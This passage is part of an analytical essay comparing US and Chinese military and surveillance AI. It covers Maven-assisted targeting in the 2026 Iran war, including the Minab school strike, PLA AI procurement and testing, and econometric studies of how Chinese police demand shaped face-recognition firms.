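If the expected war explains a difference between the US and Chinese portfolios, democracies in China's military position should buy much the same things as China does, whereas if regime type explains it, their purchases should differ from China's. By this test, most of the differences in military equipment seem to result from geography and the enemy's strengths.

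Undersea detection is the clearest case. The PLA Navy needs to find American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could sink an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan. The United States, a democracy, had the same problem with Soviet submarines during the Cold War and chose the same kind of solution, laying lines of microphones on the seabed to listen for them.

The PLA's interest in satellites and data fusion follows from its doctrine of "system destruction", which means paralyzing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. American forces cross an ocean to fight and depend heavily on satellites, so any opponent would study them. The Pentagon expects to fight far from home against an enemy with more factories nearby. Large numbers of cheap drones and supply lines that survive attack are a sensible response under any form of government.

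Democracies also develop decision-support systems. Probasco and colleagues point to American, Israeli and Ukrainian examples, and Israel and Ukraine developed theirs under the pressure of war. Chinese leaders are said to distrust their officers, which could reflect either China's political system or its military's inexperience. The Communist Party values political loyalty in its commanders, which may make the PLA less competent. But the PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979, and an inexperienced democratic army might have similar doubts about itself.

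Regime type better explains the PLA's requests for tools to use inside China. One security system had to exchange information in real time with the Ministry of Public Security's mobile police network. Several units wanted to know who was using a VPN or looking at foreign content, which makes most sense in a state that blocks much of the foreign internet. The portable deepfake equipment was for Tibet, which China already governs, so a foreign war doesn't explain it. The PLA belongs to a party that treats domestic opposition as a security threat, while American law sharply limits what soldiers may do at home.

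Those requests fit the claim that an authoritarian state wants different things from AI, but how strongly they support it depends on how common they are. The Tibet request is one of more than 9,000, and the study gives no count of similar ones. In any case, the police carry out most domestic surveillance in China.

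## What military AI in use shows

Operations provide better evidence than tenders of how well military AI works, but nearly all the evidence from operations concerns the United States, which has used AI to help find targets in several conflicts since 2017. The PLA has displayed and tested AI-enabled equipment but has not used it in a war.

### What Maven's operators see

The US military's main AI decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage program Project Maven. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Washington think tank CSIS gives the clearest public description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

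Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each potential target. An operator checks the label and selects a target. The program then shows which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel for each. The operator can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems.

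Much of the speed may come from joining up the data rather than from AI. Drew Cukor, who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If that rough figure is right, instant access to the data would by itself make an analyst about 33 times as fast.

Maven's computer vision is less impressive. In 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The models have probably improved since then, but at those rates an operator who trusted every yellow box would make more mistakes than one who ignored the boxes and looked at the images.

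### Twenty people for two thousand

The best-known result comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), 20 soldiers could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory documented the result in 2024, comparing the corps with the 2003 team that handled urgent targets and that many experts regard as the most efficient in US history.

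The corps achieved the hundredfold cut in staff in exercises, while the 2003 team was working in a real war. Sensors, networks and ordinary computers also improved over those two decades, and would have reduced the number of people needed even without AI. The comparison measures speed and staffing, not whether 20 people catch as many errors as 2,000 did. It also covers only the Army's process for artillery and missiles. Planning a day of air strikes is more complicated and normally still takes 72 hours.

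Maven nevertheless spread quickly. It had 20,000 users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licenses. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status that signals long-term funding. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. That is more than four times the total value of the priced PLA AI contracts that researchers found for 2023 and 2024.

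### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a consistent total of 13,000 in the first month, so the pace of the strikes is well established.

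It is less clear how much of that pace was due to Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always decide what to shoot. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), credits Maven with supporting almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but the Reuters story it links to is from March 20, before the campaign had reached that total.

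The number of targets hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. The published totals omit the figures needed to judge the software, such as how many targets it proposed, how many a human rejected and how long each review took. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

American forces also used drones in the Iran strikes. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioning drones and other systems with "smart AI aspects". That phrase could describe anything from navigation to target selection, so it is not evidence that American drones selected targets autonomously.

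The fast pace did not bring victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. His criticism applies more to the strategy than to Maven, which helps commanders hit targets but cannot predict whether hitting more of them will end a war.

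### Claude in Iran and Venezuela

When the war began, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. In November 2024, Palantir had agreed to bring Claude onto classified networks. Analysts can use language models to ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The models can also suggest possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency that analyzes satellite images for the Pentagon told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate, but no published measurements support it.

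Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This fits better with CSIS's description of the system, in which computer vision models detect objects and Claude helps analysts interpret them. The distinction may be small in practice, since a point of interest can become a target as soon as an analyst accepts it.

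US forces also used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. They accessed it through a Palantir system that reports do not name, and Claude's exact task is not public.

Claude was a commercial product before the military used it, so its use in Iran is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon steers what laboratories build. The war began only 15 months after Palantir's agreement with Anthropic, which shows how quickly a military can adopt a civilian model. The Pentagon also came to depend on a single supplier. After the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in early 2026, Undersecretary of Defense Emil Michael admitted that replacing Claude on classified systems would take a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

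### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

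The New York Times reported in March that a military inquiry had found the United States responsible. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

In most accounts, the military relied on outdated intelligence. The school's building had once been part of the military complex, and nobody had properly updated the record. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, sources described failures going back years. Three of them said the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence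 and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blame the people who maintained the data. They say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a known, fixed site. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's target selection process rather than AI. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

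All of these accounts could be true. Maven may have recommended the building because a record made by people listed it as part of a naval base, and an officer may then have approved the strike without checking. More accurate image recognition would probably not have helped, because the missiles hit the listed building and the record was wrong about its purpose.

A more serious possibility is that the pace of the campaign left too little time for checks. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and can prepare fixed targets in advance. If officers skipped the warnings to keep up, AI-assisted targeting contributed to the deaths even if no model made an error. So far the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry might settle it. Militaries also made such mistakes before Maven existed, as when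 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a Pentagon program launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The United States went to war with faster targeting and fewer people responsible for protecting civilians, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the harm.

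After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could do this work well. Semafor notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in their AI tools, so they do not get them. If he is right, this is some evidence that the steering claim holds in a democracy, because the Pentagon's demand for speed shaped what its contractors built.

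### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

US forces began using Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, long before the Iran war, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

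The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify who was inside. More accurate detection does not solve that problem, and may make it worse by giving commanders more vehicles to worry about.

Shabibi also examined early US strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven's introduction, but the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the rise may have had other causes.

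### Chinese parades, exercises and experiments

China has shown much of its military AI at parades. In Beijing on September 3, 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots known as "wolves". Foreign analysts could study their size and shape but could not tell from the display how well their software worked.

Exercises are slightly more informative. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during joint training with Cambodia. The footage shows that the PLA has mobile robots, but a soldier can steer such a robot by remote control, so it doesn't show that they can fight without an operator. Both countries had tested drone swarms by 2017. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small drones together that year, less than a year after the Pentagon released 103 from fighter jets, but neither test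 included an enemy trying to jam the signals.

Official writing describes ambitions more than current practice. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a September 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper called future air warfare "inevitably intelligentized".

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed recent assessment of China's advanced models. Remler concludes that the PLA is experimenting with models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and that some units have begun to use them for intelligence work. Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA, has filed patents on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow, low-flying threats. Remler judges Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, but not yet for wider use. Large models need more power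 than most weapons can supply. Running them remotely is too slow for a fast-moving missile, and an enemy can jam the connection. Old software and doubts about who is accountable for errors also slow adoption.

The evidence that the PLA uses these models is fairly thin. Much of it comes from CSET's procurement records, which mainly show demand. Patents are limited evidence too, since the inventions they describe may never be used outside a laboratory. Remler himself says public sources cannot fully establish how ready the models are for military use. CSET's latest study of PLA tenders still urges analysts to look for "early signs" of operational deployment.

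The United States has used language models in war and China has not, and the simplest explanation is that the United States has been at war. Weaker Chinese models do not explain the difference. Remler uses programming tests to judge whether the models are useful to the military, and on one of these tests Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.6. The technical obstacles Remler lists, such as jamming and limited power, also apply to American models. US forces largely avoided these obstacles by using Claude for analysis and planning at headquarters, and PLA units could do the same with Chinese models.

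A 2024 CSET study drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, some by PLA officers, in which experts discussed obstacles their own country faces in developing and using military AI. The articles are useful because they were not written for foreigners, though officers who want bigger budgets have a reason to emphasize shortcomings. They also predate DeepSeek's rise.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

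The PLA has not fought a war recently, so outsiders have never seen it use AI against a real enemy. In an exercise, the organizers know where the targets are, decide how much jamming to allow, and can keep the results secret. War leaves evidence that no military fully controls, including wreckage, satellite images, survivors and the enemy's own investigations. Other countries have used Chinese weapons in combat. Pakistan flew Chinese-made fighters against India in May 2025, but that tested the aircraft and missiles rather than the PLA's decision support software.

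A simple formula shows what this does to any count of mistakes:

**expected known errors = strikes × error rate × chance that outsiders learn of an error**

The PLA has carried out no known AI-assisted strikes in war, so the formula gives the PLA a total of zero however bad its software is. The American total could be high because the software is poor, because US forces carry out thousands of strikes, or because outsiders have a good chance of discovering mistakes.

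American openness has limits. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but its count excluded people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that when Democrats in Congress pressed Cooper about Minab in May 2026, he said the investigation was "coming to an end". Six months later, the findings were still not public. Most of what is known came from leaks, journalists, Airwars and Iranian officials. A similar Chinese mistake abroad might also come to light through its victims, but China has no independent press or legislature that could force its army to explain what went wrong.

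The United States therefore has a much longer public record than China of using AI in war, including errors in that use. That record, like Israel's and Ukraine's, is evidence against a simple version of the restraint claim, in which democracies hold back and authoritarian states do not. It does not show that the PLA would be more careful, because the PLA has not been at war and so has had no chance to show restraint in one. Russia would be a better test of how an authoritarian state uses AI in combat, because it has been fighting in Ukraine throughout the recent advances in AI.

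## What econometric studies of surveillance purchasing show

The PLA's software is untested in war, but Chinese police have been buying face recognition since the early 2010s. Government databases list the contracts and the software that the winning firms later released. Economists have used these records to test whether police demand changes what companies make. Their studies are the strongest causal evidence that a state's priorities shape AI, because they follow the same firms before and after the state becomes a customer.

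### How unrest leads police to buy face recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records. The first covers 9,267 events of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. The second contains 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies, found by searching 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 firms that make face recognition software. The third counts the software that these firms registered with the industry ministry. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province.

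Places with more protests might buy more face recognition simply because they are larger or richer. The researchers therefore compared each prefecture (a unit below the province, usually a city and its surroundings) with itself over time:

**police purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls**

The prefecture effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a place, and the quarter effect accounts for whatever changes across China at once, such as a new national policy. The controls allow for differences in local income, population and government revenue. The estimate of β was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by a fifth of a standard deviation. Based on the study's summary figures, this is roughly 18 more events and 0.7 more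 contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 such contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest and rose most in the quarter after it, which is consistent with the police reacting to it.

Some other factor could still cause both unrest and police purchases. For example, a new local leader might provoke protests and also like buying technology. The researchers therefore used the weather as an instrument, meaning something that affects unrest but has no other plausible influence on police purchases. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting, but it gives a police chief no reason to buy software months later. An algorithm searched combinations of 18 weather measurements for those that best predicted unrest, and the best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted,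 the researchers estimated β at 0.38.

The higher figure, 0.38, is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a single random division of the data. Across 100 such divisions, the median was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. Another weakness is that weather predicted unrest well only when combined with unrest elsewhere. Still, both methods found an effect in the same direction, and unrest probably does lead Chinese police to buy face recognition.

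The police seem to have meant to use what they bought. After unrest, they also ordered more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

### Whether the software reduced later unrest

Comparing unrest in places with and without face recognition would be misleading, because the police buy it where unrest is already common. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police had already bought more. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate was:

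**effect of protest weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI already bought**

The effect was 0.92 at an average level of past purchases and 0.69, a quarter lower, at one standard deviation above average. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both the software and many cameras, although cameras alone made no measurable difference. Face recognition at other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest either.

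This result is weaker than the one on purchases. In two of the study's four versions, the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. A department that bought software may also have recruited informers or pressured protesters' employers, and the contract data would not show it. The researchers checked two rival explanations, police hiring and local leaders' career ambitions, and neither accounted for the pattern.

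### What firms released after a police contract

Police contracts also led suppliers to produce more software. The researchers classified a firm's first government contract as politically motivated if a public security agency awarded it in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They inferred the motive from timing, since no contract states one. Two years later, the winners of these contracts had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%.

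| Comparison, two years after the contract | All software | For government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police contract after unrest | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Same, using unrest predicted from weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Police contract compared with another agency's contract, both after unrest | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Same, allowing for the size of the firm and contract | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The totals include general-purpose software that fits neither category. Before their contracts, the winning firms had not been releasing software faster than other firms, which makes it less likely that the police chose firms that were already about to grow. The last row calls for caution, because the advantage of a police contract over another agency's shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers allowed for firm and contract size. They argue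 that this adjustment goes too far, because a large payment is one of the ways a police contract helps a firm. A version of the same test that used the weather found a significant advantage of about four products.

The mix of products matters as well as the number when judging whether states steer AI. Before their first contracts, firms had released on average 6.3 government products and 9.3 commercial ones. Both kinds then rose by about 55%. By this measure, police contracts made face recognition firms grow without turning them away from the commercial market. Contracts in calm places also increased commercial software, so unrest better explains why police bought the software than why the suppliers grew.

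Beraja and colleagues also report that a politically motivated police contract tripled a firm's chance of starting to export. The estimated increase is three to four percentage points, yet only 1% of the firms with such contracts exported anything. The estimate can exceed that share because it gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it probably reflects a few large companies.

### How police data improves commercial products

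Access to police data may explain some of the growth. A firm that runs face recognition for a city's police can train an algorithm on footage of the same people from many angles, then adapt it for a shop that wants to track customers between aisles. The firm can reuse the data or the algorithm without taking anything away from the police, whereas an engineer can only work on one project at a time.

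Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the value of the data from the other benefits of a police contract, such as money and connections. They compared contracts in prefectures with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person ("data-rich") with contracts in the rest ("data-scarce"):

**effect of more data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract**

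Three years after a contract, firms had released 7.7 additional commercial products if the contract was data-rich and 5.8 if it was data-scarce. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20% of what the firms had released before. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 52%. More data therefore helped firms' commercial business but also shifted them somewhat toward government work.

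About a quarter of the commercial increase after a data-rich contract can be attributed to the additional data. The rest came with any police contract, though even a poorly equipped police force has some footage to share. The result held when the researchers excluded Beijing, Shanghai and contracts in a firm's home province, and controlled for contract value and prefecture wealth.

However, the researchers inferred access to data from the number of cameras nearby and did not observe any data changing hands. In the conference discussion *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) questioned dividing the number of cameras by population. If Harbin had 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing had 50,000 for 2.9 million, a contract in Daqing would count as richer in data, although Harbin films more people. In the published paper, the researchers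 respond that repeated images of the same face are especially useful for training, and they find a similar result when they count cameras without dividing by population.

Bombardini's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that police forces with many cameras may be better at spotting firms with good prospects. The firms that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded. The published version adjusts for those differences and shows no divergence in output before the contracts, but police buyers could have noticed promise that does not appear in the data.

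### Sales of surveillance AI abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same group of economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) then collected data on 1,636 international deals for these products from 2008 to 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States had 215.

The two countries differ more in their customers. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese firms and 2.4 with American ones, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 and 0.8. Poorer countries may buy Chinese technology for many reasons, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and drones. Relative to those products, Chinese surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than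 to a mature democracy, while the difference for American surveillance AI was close to zero.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. The researchers found no such pattern for American surveillance AI, for other Chinese technology or for mature democracies.

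These findings support a link between Chinese police demand and Chinese firms' exports, but other explanations remain possible. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidizes the sales as foreign policy, or whether Chinese products are cheaper. American companies' own bans on sales do not seem to explain the difference, since a similar pattern appears before Microsoft adopted the first such ban in 2018. The definition of surveillance AI is also broad enough that the data include a deal in which the German company Bosch equipped a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China with security systems.

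Whether the imports damaged democracy is much less certain. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but a government becoming more repressive would both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The researchers do not interpret the link as causal. They found a similar, though less precisely estimated, decline among regimes that bought from the United States. Of 21 countries with high imports of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports, but with so few countries the difference could easily be due to chance.

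### The argument that autocracy and AI reinforce each other

Economists have usually expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear losing their companies and rulers fear the changes new technology brings. *AI-tocracy* describes a possible exception in which unrest prompts the police to buy AI, the AI makes unrest less likely, and the contracts help firms develop better AI, which the police can then buy. If this cycle outweighs the usual disadvantages, an autocracy could stay both stable and inventive.

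The study tests most of this cycle but not the last step. It shows that firms released more software after police contracts, but not that the new software made later police purchases more effective, which is necessary to complete the cycle. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

The cycle also does not require an autocracy. *AI-tocracy* compares the Chinese case with Soviet aerospace, imperial German chemistry, DARPA, the Israeli military's support for technology companies and the French nuclear program. Autocracy matters most at the start, because rulers who see protest as a danger have more reason to pay for software that prevents it. The paper does not test this point in a democracy. Applying the same method to American police departments would show whether they, too, buy more surveillance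 software after protests.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

The studies measure innovation by counting software registrations. Beraja and colleagues say these products are generally small inventions, so a 49% increase in software does not mean a 49% increase in scientific progress. A firm might also register one program as several products to look more experienced. Two findings support the measure. Firms with more registered software have higher market values, and the results hold when the researchers count only first versions and major upgrades. The split between government and commercial software is less reliable than the total, because the program that sorted products by intended customer had a median accuracy of 72%.

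The unrest data are noisy as well. Only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the rest are public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. China's censors also influence what appears in the news. The researchers reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that their results are similar for all three kinds of event. Random errors would usually make a real effect look smaller, so systematic errors are more worrying. For example, if police who buy face recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, the software will seem to have prevented protests that took place.

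Face recognition firms that never won a government contract, but had their headquarters in places with unrest, released 24 more products over the following two years. This effect seems implausibly large, at more than double the apparent benefit of winning a police contract. The researchers treat it as a possible sign that innovation spreads from winners to other firms. A more likely explanation is that unrest and software companies both grew in busy cities. This weakens the main result slightly, although most winners had their headquarters elsewhere and the estimates based on weather are similar.

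Police demand could also draw engineers away from other kinds of AI. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without contracts suffered, but they looked only at other face recognition firms, so a robotics company that lost its vision engineers to a police supplier would not appear in their data. In an earlier version of the data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) modeled this risk and concluded that surveillance demand might promote growth while distorting innovation and crowding out other work.

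These studies provide little evidence of how the state influences language model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Such developers have little use for street footage and sell mostly to offices and consumers, so a police contract offers them less. The contracts studied also date from before 2020, when Chinese language models were a minor business.

### Defense research in the United States and its allies

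Democratic governments steer private research too, and the clearest evidence comes from defense. According to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, defense is the main source of public research spending in the United States, at $78 billion in 2016. Military funding might replace research that companies would have paid for themselves, or lead them to do more.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested this with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and on firms in France. As in the police studies, the problem was that governments may favor industries that are already growing. As an instrument, they used the predicted change in each industry's defense research. Military budgets tend to rise because of wars and threats, as they did after 2001, and seldom because an industry has good commercial prospects.

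"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm raised privately funded research there by 5% to 6%. (ITIF reported 4.3%, from an earlier draft.) The extra private research also raised productivity. A government can therefore steer private research toward an industry such as aerospace by funding more research there, and it doesn't have to be autocratic to do so.

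Moretti and colleagues also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries. One state's military priorities can therefore influence another country's research portfolio, so similar portfolios do not prove that two governments had the same priorities. The study covers OECD countries, which do not include China, so it cannot show how much American defense spending has influenced Chinese companies.

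The sizes of the Chinese and OECD results can't be directly compared. The police studies count software in one narrow field, while the defense study measures research spending across whole industries, with no separate figure for AI. The 49% and 5% figures are therefore not evidence that Chinese police steer companies ten times as strongly as the Pentagon does.

Public data can influence American companies as well. Beraja and colleagues cite research by Abhishek Nagaraj, who found that maps from Landsat, a US government satellite program, led to more gold discoveries and helped new firms enter the business. Anyone could use those maps, while a Chinese firm needs a contract to get police video. The Chinese arrangement gives officials more influence over who benefits and may protect established suppliers from new competitors. Beraja and colleagues also cite a study of American patents for artificial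 limbs, in which firms tended to specialize in what the government wanted after wartime demand rose, whereas the Chinese firms released more products of every kind.

### Why the results do not describe the whole portfolio

These studies compare prefectures or firms with one another and remove whatever changed across China at the same time. This makes them convincing but also limits them. If the 2017 national AI plan had pushed every firm toward surveillance equally, the estimates would show no effect from it. The studies can show that winning a contract changed a firm, but not how different Chinese AI would be if the police had bought nothing.

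Only 1,095 of the 7,837 face recognition firms (14%) received a public security contract, and face recognition is only one part of computer vision. If the engineers who wrote the additional software came from other AI companies, national software output could have risen by much less than the firm-level results suggest.

Bombardini proposed testing whether police demand shapes the direction of innovation by checking whether China specializes in face recognition more than in other kinds of AI. The evidence from publications is mixed. Chinese researchers favor computer vision, but the share of their computer vision work devoted to surveillance did not rise as police purchases grew. Police demand may have affected products more than scientific research.

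A better test would track engineers, investment and products in face recognition, language models, robotics and medical AI, both in China and in a country with a similar industry but less police demand. If the fields other than face recognition kept growing as fast in China as in the other country, surveillance purchases probably added to China's total AI work. If those fields fell behind as the police bought more, the purchases would have drawn resources away from them.

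## What surveillance systems in use show

Contract records show what Chinese police bought, but not what the software does in use. Most evidence about surveillance in operation comes from procurement papers, leaked files, analysis of police apps, and the reports AI companies publish when they ban users. These sources lean toward abuses, because people rarely leak files about beneficial uses such as finding a lost child. Court records and public audits provide further evidence about American systems.

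### Faces, gaits and city cameras

A face recognition system finds a face in a video frame and converts it into a list of numbers, using a neural network trained so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the list with those stored for people on a watchlist, and raises an alert when two are similar enough. False alerts increase with both the crowd and the watchlist:

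**false alerts per day = people scanned × people on the watchlist × chance that two strangers match**

If a station camera scans 10,000 people a day against a watchlist of 10,000, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, officers will get about 100 false alerts a day. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the system would miss more wanted people. Phone and travel records can help officers rule out false matches, which is one reason police want to link them to the cameras.

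Gait recognition compares the outline and movement of a whole body over several steps, so it can work from behind or when someone's face is covered. Watrix, a Beijing company, told the Associated Press in 2018 that its software identified people up to 50 meters away with 94% accuracy, and that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using it. The company's accuracy figure gives little indication of how many false alerts the software would produce in a crowd of thousands.

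China publishes no full count of its cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites outside estimates in the hundreds of millions, including one of 600 million for the national network, Skynet. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police tracked down people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them at home. By then many police forces had combined cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases, so these people may have been identified by something other than face recognition.

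Cities use the same cameras for ordinary services. The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, such as emergency calls and waste violations, and by 2021 it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023, one town in the district issued a tender, which Baidu won, for software that spots illegally parked cars and sounds an alarm when a crowd gathers. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou had recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The story is plausible, but the newspaper had little reason to report false matches.

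The harder problem for Chinese police is getting agencies to share what they collect. In a RAND study, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) argues that Xi Jinping centralized political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. Mei sees AI as a workaround that gives leaders a better view of local agencies without reorganizing them, but warns that it may also create new vulnerabilities.

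At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, companies advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). A camera can estimate a pulse from small changes in skin color, but it has no comparable signal for motivation. Ryan and colleagues caution that the officials who adopt these systems and the companies that sell them have reasons to exaggerate.

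### The policing platform in Xinjiang

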